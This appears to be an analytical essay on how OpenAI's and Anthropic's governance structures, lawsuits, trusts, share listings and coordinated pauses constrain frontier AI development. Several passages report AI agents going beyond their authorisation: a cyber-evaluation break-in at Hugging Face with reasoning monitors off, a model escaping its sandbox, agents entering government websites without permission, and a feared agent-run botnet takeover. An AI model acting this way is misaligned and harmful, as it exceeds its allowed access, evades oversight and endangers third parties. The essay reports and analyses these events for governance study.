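Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, tried to enforce its founding purpose himself. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. The defendants replied that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when his co-founders refused, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

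The trial ended in May 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Claims for breach of charitable trust had a three-year limit, so Musk could not sue over a breach he knew about before August 2021. OpenAI argued that the three years had started by 2019, when it created the for-profit subsidiary. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it.

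The jury decided when Musk knew enough to sue, but nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "a substantive one", which is true only of the timing, and his claim that the jury had rejected Musk's stories goes beyond the question it answered. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal. The appeal would have to begin with the time limit, so even a win would probably lead to another trial rather than directly to a finding of breach.

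The case shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual change. The charity can argue that its new subsidiary still serves the mission if he sues at the first sign of trouble, and that he sued years too late if he waits until the harm is obvious. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a comparable suit, and is therefore better placed to challenge such a change.

By getting to trial, Musk did force OpenAI's leaders to testify and hand over documents. Much of what outsiders know about how the non-profit uses its powers comes from that evidence.

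### One year after the restructuring

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in its September review of OpenAI's compliance and counts it as encouraging. The committee has evidently used its power, but outsiders can't tell whether it stopped anything dangerous without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long.

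In their review, the campaigners are more critical of the non-profit's resources. They found no public evidence that it employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the non-profit's main remaining power is a veto over the company's safety decisions. A committee of part-time directors will struggle to use that veto well if it depends on the company for all its information.

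The break-in at Hugging Face was the hardest test of OpenAI's founding purpose so far. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to one of its cyber evaluations, but advised that they did not have to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI has admitted that the monitors meant to read the models' reasoning were not running during these evaluations. Not For Private Gain therefore rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission.

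The evidence of poor safety practice is stronger than the evidence of a breach of the duty to put the mission first. That duty applies to directors, but employees seem to have made these decisions, and nobody has shown that a director traded safety for money. This helps OpenAI's defence, but it also reveals a gap in the agreement, because the most dangerous decisions may never reach the directors. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, and Bonta's office has opened its own.

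In September the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. A board member who states this concern publicly when he joins is less likely to approve whatever the company wants.

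His appointment also met a deadline, since the non-profit needed a second director from outside the company's board within a year of the restructuring. California's text requires a "current" director, which would exclude Christiano if it meant someone already on the non-profit's board in October 2025. But Delaware's version omits the word, and his appointment clearly serves the rule's purpose.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. When the company wants to do something that might harm the mission, most of the people who should object on the Foundation's behalf also have duties to the company's shareholders. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the difference between the two roles, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

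Campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May about the board published an OpenAI Report Card around the first anniversary. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control, "but not the intent". They also listed business dealings between OpenAI and firms in which its leaders have a personal stake. The largest was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity. Although a stake does not prove that anyone influenced a contract, it matters to the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent, because the company's board itself decides which directors qualify.

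Their charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring is weaker than their others. OpenAI did drop the word from a mission statement, but the legal purpose that the campaigners quoted in April 2025, before the restructuring, did not contain it. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found in September that the mission had not changed.

OpenAI's own account is much more favourable. When the restructuring took effect, Taylor said that the non-profit "remains in control of the for-profit" and now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The OpenAI Foundation lists programmes in health, AI resilience and support for civil society, and describes its task as spreading AI's benefits and preparing for its challenges. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, which is a large sum for a new foundation but, as Not For Private Gain points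 out, less than 1% of a stake that had grown to almost $200 billion.

OpenAI could answer several of these criticisms in its first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October and had not appeared by September. The campaigners want OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the stop-and-assist clause and what the committee knew before the break-in.

### If the directors refused to stop

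Suppose that in 2027 a careful rival is clearly about to build AGI, and OpenAI's directors decide to keep competing. A lawyer for Bonta or Jennings could reasonably argue that this decision is a safety issue, because the Charter gives safety as the reason for the stop-and-assist clause. On safety issues, the directors may consider only the mission. If their emails were full of revenue forecasts, they would have trouble showing that they had followed that rule.

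But they could reply that they had considered only the mission and sincerely believed that humanity would be better off if OpenAI developed AGI first. A court would be reluctant to overrule them when the question concerns unreleased AI models and experts disagree about the answer. The table shows what each possible enforcer could do.

| Enforcer | What they can compel | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
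| Non-profit's board | New directors for the company; no change to its mission without consent | Anything, unless directors who mostly sit on both boards choose to act |
| Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | Whether OpenAI helps a rival |
| Attorneys general | Publication of the Charter, reports, meetings and notice; a court case over directors' duties | Whether an honest judgement about the mission was right |
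| Shareholders | Removal of some directors; a lawsuit over the balance of interests | How directors strike that balance, within wide limits |
| Donors | Testimony and documents, if a judge lets the case proceed | The alleged breach, if they sue too late |

Members of the public can compel nothing directly. They can complain to an attorney general, as the campaigners did with some success.

The enforceable duties mostly concern procedure, such as who appoints directors and who must be told what. The directors still decide how dangerous a model is, whether a rival deserves help and what benefits humanity. An enforcer could prove that they considered the wrong things or considered nothing, but it would be much harder to prove that they reached the wrong answer.

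### What a share listing would change

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum does not forbid this, and the non-profit can keep its special shares, which carry the power to appoint directors, after the listing. OpenAI would generally need the non-profit's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the committee's contractual rights, will survive the listing.

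Listing OpenAI's shares would allow more shareholders to sue. At a valuation of $800 billion, the 2% stake that Delaware law requires is worth $16 billion, and only a few very large investors could reach that even by combining their holdings. Once the shares are listed, a $2 million stake would be enough. Some of the new plaintiffs might want the directors to give the mission more weight, but most people who buy shares hope to make money. Safety and security decisions would have some protection, because the company's certificate requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests when making them.

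The non-profit's control over the board could also weaken. Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months without the non-profit. While the non-profit owns 26% of the shares, other shareholders would need the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares to dismiss a director against its wishes, if each share carries one vote. If new share issues cut its stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. Investors could therefore dismiss directors for being cautious, but the non-profit would still choose the replacements.

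One clear advantage of a listing for outsiders is that OpenAI would have to disclose serious risks and its directors' business interests in filings to investors, under securities laws with real penalties. Anthropic disclosed in such a filing that it had reached its threshold for automated research. If the listing also required changes to the non-profit's rights, the attorneys general would get their 21 days' notice. They would be dealing with a company that urgently wanted to complete a transaction, as they were when they won their concessions in 2025.

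## Can Anthropic's trust protect its founding purpose?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, before OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business is, so its directors can lawfully balance that purpose against profit in almost any way, as long as their decision is informed. Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors. A non-profit chooses them at OpenAI, while Anthropic divides the choice between its co-founders and a trust.

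### The trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make money, so it created the trust as an outside body that would elect some of its directors.

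Under the 2023 plan in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would gain board seats in stages as time passed and the company raised money. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. In October the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

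Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The list of trustees supports his view. The prospectus puts AI safety first among their areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees made their name in it.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said this might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

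### Five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus creates five classes of common stock, and most of them separate voting power from money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
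| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, together worth 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Full |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Four co-founders can therefore decide any general vote now, and two could if only three remained.

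Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which reduces their personal interest in profit, but each would still keep shares worth about $4 billion.

Founders often keep control of listed companies this way. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's design is unusual in that people with no money at stake elect directors.

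### Who fills the seven seats

The prospectus says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. But a few days before the listing, the Associated Press reported that the trust can fill only three seats by itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

| Seats | Who elects the director | Whose consent is also necessary | Who can remove the director |
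|---|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody's | The trust |
| One | The trust, which also nominates the candidate | The board's nominating committee | The trust, with the committee's consent |
| Three | Class A and Class F shareholders, so in practice the co-founders | Nobody's | The same shareholders |

Both counts are correct. Four of the seven directors, a majority, are Class T directors, but the trust needs the nominating committee's agreement to appoint or remove the fourth. The word "generally" in the prospectus allows for that exception.

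Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, already sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires companies to fill this committee with independent directors, but it exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

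The committee can reject the trust's candidates but cannot appoint its own, so the seventh director will probably be someone both sides accept. This is a reasonable way to choose a tie-breaker, but it gives the trust much less power than controlling the board would.

The trust has not always used its power to choose a majority of Anthropic's board. In early October, its three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust's fourth director had resigned in May and that the trust had not yet named a replacement. The other three directors were Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, who is Anthropic's chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Because the chief executive could break ties under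 the charter then in force, the trust went more than four months without the majority it was entitled to.

### A dispute over one model

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic finishes a model that could earn $10 billion in six months. The trustees think it is too dangerous to release until better safeguards are ready. The chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are adequate and wants to release it now.

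The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. But the board oversees management, and four directors could presumably insist on a delay.

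The table assumes that the three directors whom the shareholders elected support the chief executive.

| Directors who vote for a delay | Result | What the trust can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's three and the seventh director | Delay, by 4 to 3 | It has already prevailed |
| The trust's three only | Release, by 4 to 3 | Replace the seventh director, if the nominating committee consents |
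| Two of the trust's three and the seventh director | Release, by 4 to 3 | Replace the director who disagreed, without anyone's consent |
| The trust's three, with the seventh seat vacant | A 3–3 tie, which the chief executive would break if the October rule still applied | Fill the seat, if the committee consents |

The founders can block the trust in the second case by protecting the seventh director, and in the fourth by rejecting the trust's candidates. The trust is strongest in the third case, but replacing a director takes time, and customers might use the model for weeks before the new director could vote. Trust-elected directors are also free to disagree with the trustees, since they owe their duties to the company.

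Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion. He told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine directors' everyday decisions. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, he said, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

Outside investors could do little to force the release. They cannot outvote the founders, and anyone with $2 million of shares (about 24,000 at the offer price) could sue over the balance the directors struck but would probably lose. The design therefore protects a cautious decision from shareholders much better than it protects the public if the founders make an incautious one.

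The trustees would still have some informal power. They could resign and explain why, which would embarrass a listed company in front of its investors as well as the public. Gadinis thinks the pressure on public companies to answer questions could be as powerful as the formal mechanisms. That may be true for subjects investors already ask about, but they can't ask about a danger they have never heard of.

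The trustees could also be the ones who wanted to release the model, and the voting rules don't favour the more careful side. A trustee from global health might think that people would die if a delay held back medical research, while the founders worried about misuse. The three directors whom the founders control would then need the seventh director's support to stop the release, unless the chief executive had already decided to wait.

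### Changing the trust's powers

A trust that shareholders can easily abolish gives little protection. In 2023, Anthropic built failsafes into the trust that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. This was sensible for an untested institution, because trustees who behaved badly would otherwise have been impossible to remove.

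Just before the listing, Anthropic's charter appeared stricter. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock would end its power over the board, and the company could do this only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and presumed that the means of dissolving it were in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appeared to be party to a private voting agreement, which might restrict whom it can appoint. Anthropic should publish both documents, since nobody can judge the trust's independence without knowing what it has agreed to.

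Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, under the new share classes, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This suggests that the 50.1% from the Class F share is not enough alone, and that the employees' Class E votes are part of the protection. Stokel-Walker similarly says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

The employees' vote is a check on the founders in ordinary times. If the founders tried to weaken the trust because it had become inconvenient, staff who cared about the mission could refuse to help. The vote is a less reliable check in a crisis. If the trustees tried to stop a valuable release or remove a popular chief executive, Anthropic's employees might side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Many would have a personal interest in the company's share price, and they would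 have a formal vote as well as the threat to leave.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will control all of the general vote, which elects three directors. The trust will keep its own seats, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

At that point the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This matters most if the trust's share is gone too. A hostile investor who bought most of the voting shares could win only two or three of the seven seats at the first annual election, and would need a second election to get a majority. According to KSL, Anthropic also says that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share. But those provisions give directors so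 much discretion that they offer fairly weak protection.

### The case Anthropic makes to investors

In its filing, Anthropic argues that trustees who gain nothing from its financial performance are independent enough to judge whether it is striking the right balance. It describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders.

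The founders' votes keep investors from taking over Anthropic, and the trust is supposed to keep the founders from abandoning the mission. Gadinis illustrated the danger from investors with Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that refusing him would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the forum's users. Anthropic's structure deals well with an offer like Musk's, but its protection against the founders is less convincing because it depends on a director whom a committee that includes a founder can reject.

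Anthropic also has to warn investors about what they are giving up, and its prospectus lists the risks of the governance structure in a separate group. It says that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The cover page adds that directors must weigh other things besides investors' financial interests. Buyers therefore had notice that the board might accept lower returns to avoid causing harm.

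Anthropic gives investors reasons to think it won't accept much lower returns. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes clear that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A prospectus is a sales document checked by lawyers, so a muted tone does not prove that the founders care less about safety. But investors could cite the prospectus if Anthropic later made a sacrifice it had led them not to expect.

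Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider their models' restrictions if they had to compete with open Chinese models that answer almost anything. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and so may not ask the right questions about it. This second concern is harder to fix with voting rules, because founders who are sure their product helps humanity will see no conflict between releasing it and the mission, and the trustees would have to notice any conflict themselves.

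Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed the same problem with Frazier on *Lawfare*'s podcast. According to Frazier's summary in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), they discussed what would make a commitment to safety durable even when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's design has one clear advantage over a written pledge in this respect, because the trust can replace three directors without persuading anyone whose wealth depends on the company. The design could be more durable if the trust also had the final say over the fourth director.

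Experience with other companies offers little help in judging whether the trust will work. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic, and an eyewear company's board rarely has to weigh profit against the risk of a catastrophe.

### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares privately. Nearly $2 billion of the total, about $119.5 billion, went to existing shareholders who sold shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the public offering had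 raised a record $81.3 billion even before the banks used their option to buy extra shares, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), and the second at $88.91. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares that gave them almost no say in how the company is run.

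The private buyers have no general vote either. Neither do Amazon and Google on their Class N shares, although they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. But some of these firms also supply Anthropic with chips and computing power. As Zinner explains, their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, because the contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

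These contracts are probably a greater threat to a long safety delay than shareholders are. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Neither the trust nor the founders can vote to change what Anthropic owes. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing after fees, enough to cover more than a year of those payments. But its commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion, so it could not afford to hold back its best products for several years.

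Less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic announced its voluntary pause on releasing new advanced models. This is encouraging evidence that a listed AI company can still choose to delay releases. The pause does not test the trust, because the company's leaders wanted it and the trustees did not have to overrule them.

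## How does competition weaken charters, and can rivals slow down together?

Anthropic was well placed to pause in November because it had just raised a record sum and its founders controlled the general vote. Critics of founding charters expect such restraint to be rare and brief, even under a well-drafted charter.

One argument is that competition weakens charters by making them expensive to keep. A company that holds back a model loses the revenue from it. Some customers move to a rival, which can then buy more computing power and has a better chance of building the next leading model. Investors may follow the customers, and so may researchers who want to work on the strongest systems. As the company grows, the same promise costs it more, and its leaders have more reason to look for an exception. A promise that one company makes alone is therefore likely to weaken as the stakes rise.

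Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause because rivals might not match it, and Google cited global competition when it deleted its list of forbidden applications. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

The claim that investors and staff will leave is weaker. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors evidently did not punish the delay, though they may have liked something else in the announcement.

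Researchers also leave companies that they think are moving too fast. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that the industry would build models nobody could control. Amodei argues that competition for staff can spread good practices. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. This competition probably rewards safety practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice, but it is much less likely to reward a company for giving up its lead.

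### A model with two developers

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause work on a powerful new model until its safeguards are ready. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in arbitrary units that combine profit, position and safety.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both proceed and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

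Trust doesn't remove the incentive to proceed. If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A and proceeding is worth 4q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 3q. Proceeding is therefore better by 1, even if A is certain that B will pause. In these terms, OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause committed it to accepting 0, the payoff for pausing while a rival proceeds.

Now suppose a company has to pay a fine of 2 if it proceeds while the other pauses. Proceeding alone is then worth 2, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause, so neither company has a reason to break the pause. But if both are already proceeding, a company that stops alone still drops from 1 to 0. Both pausing and both proceeding are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is still worth 3q to A and proceeding is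 worth 1 + q, so A should pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause.

A fine also has no effect unless somebody can detect a breach, and a company can train a model in its own data centres without outsiders noticing. If the chance of detection is d, A should pause only if q × d is greater than one half. With a 75% chance of detection, A would have to be more than two-thirds sure that B would pause. With a 50% chance, A would gain nothing by pausing even if it were certain that B would. A larger fine can make up for weak inspection. With a fine of 8 and a 50% chance of detection, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to pause.

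A legislature could go further and fine any company that proceeds, whatever its rivals do. If detection were certain, a fine of 2 would reduce the value of proceeding together to −1 for each company. Stopping alone would then be better than proceeding together, so each company would pause without having to trust the other. This is the main advantage of a law over an agreement between companies.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which can deter cheating in place of a fine. Suppose they decide each year whether to pause, and B never pauses again if A cheats. A gains 1 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in every later year, so A benefits from cheating only if it values each year at less than a third of the one before. But if A expects to win the race this year, it has little reason to care what B does next year. Very short timelines therefore make voluntary cooperation harder when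 it would be most useful.

All these figures leave out the risk that a company can't control what it builds. Suppose A and B each see a 20% chance that proceeding alone would end in a disaster worth −10 to the company responsible. Proceeding alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so a joint pause is stable without a fine. A frightening accident can have the same effect as a fine if it convinces companies that the danger is greater than they thought.

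### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI held back three times within six weeks in 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during tests. The pause covered some reinforcement learning and was due to last two weeks.

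An incident explains this pause better than the Charter does, but OpenAI did not pause in July after its agents crashed an internal server. By mid-August, the break-in at Hugging Face was public and OpenAI had warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold, so outside pressure and OpenAI's own safety rules probably both contributed.

OpenAI went further in the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without permission.

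Outside pressure had been growing for weeks. Earlier in September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects his statement with resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the company's own security disclosures. On 12 September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. But the escape explains OpenAI's own pause more directly, because the company stopped the kind of work in which the escape had happened and later resumed frontier training without live internet access.

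A less flattering possible reason for the pause is that OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. Pausing training would free chips for paying customers, which may have made the pause cheaper, but there is no evidence that this was the reason for it. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that they had paused "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

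On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's safety rules best explain this decision, because the model fell short of an internal standard before any customer could use it.

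The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI commented, which makes a publicity motive somewhat less likely, although executives were due at the White House the next day. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond what they authorised. A company can lose business to rivals by releasing an unreliable product as well as by releasing a good one late.

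All three decisions are consistent with the Charter's commitment to safety, but the reasons OpenAI gave were specific failures and missing safeguards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, employees' warnings and the Charter were not enough to make OpenAI act until something went wrong.

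The pauses are still evidence against the crude version of the competitive argument, that no company ever gives anything up alone. They barely test the more careful version, because the companies gave up little. One pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Investors did not pull out either. In late September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

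### Four proposals for slowing down together

A longer slowdown would probably require the companies to act together, and they and their staff made several proposals to do this between July and November 2026. After the July statement, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published new proposals on 30 November. The table lists what each proposal committed its supporters to.

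| Proposal | What they promised | On what condition | Who would verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing themselves; they asked the US government to support tools for slowing down | None | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access | None for the evaluators; limits on pace depend on other companies and governments | Evaluators such as METR |
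| OpenAI, 30 November | Never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | Shared capability limits depend on other companies agreeing | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 30 November | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and a delay to its next pretraining run | None for these steps; a longer wait depends on a law | Evaluators already working inside Anthropic could check |

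The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories wanted this option in case AI advanced faster than people could manage, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement.

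John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the two-developer model, a public statement like this could raise each company's estimate of q, the chance that the other would pause, though probably not by much, because signing required nothing of the companies. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Three weeks later, OpenAI briefly stopped part of its training.

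Amodei gave two reasons for wanting more than this by September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it studying current models. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

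His plan had three steps. First, each company would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators had started work by the end of November.

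Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk supported the proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct" but that parts of it needed more thought. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but stressed that AI's benefits should spread widely and that a handful of organisations must not control it. Altman's is the only specific commitment in White's account of these reactions, and it covers access for evaluators, not how fast OpenAI may develop AI.

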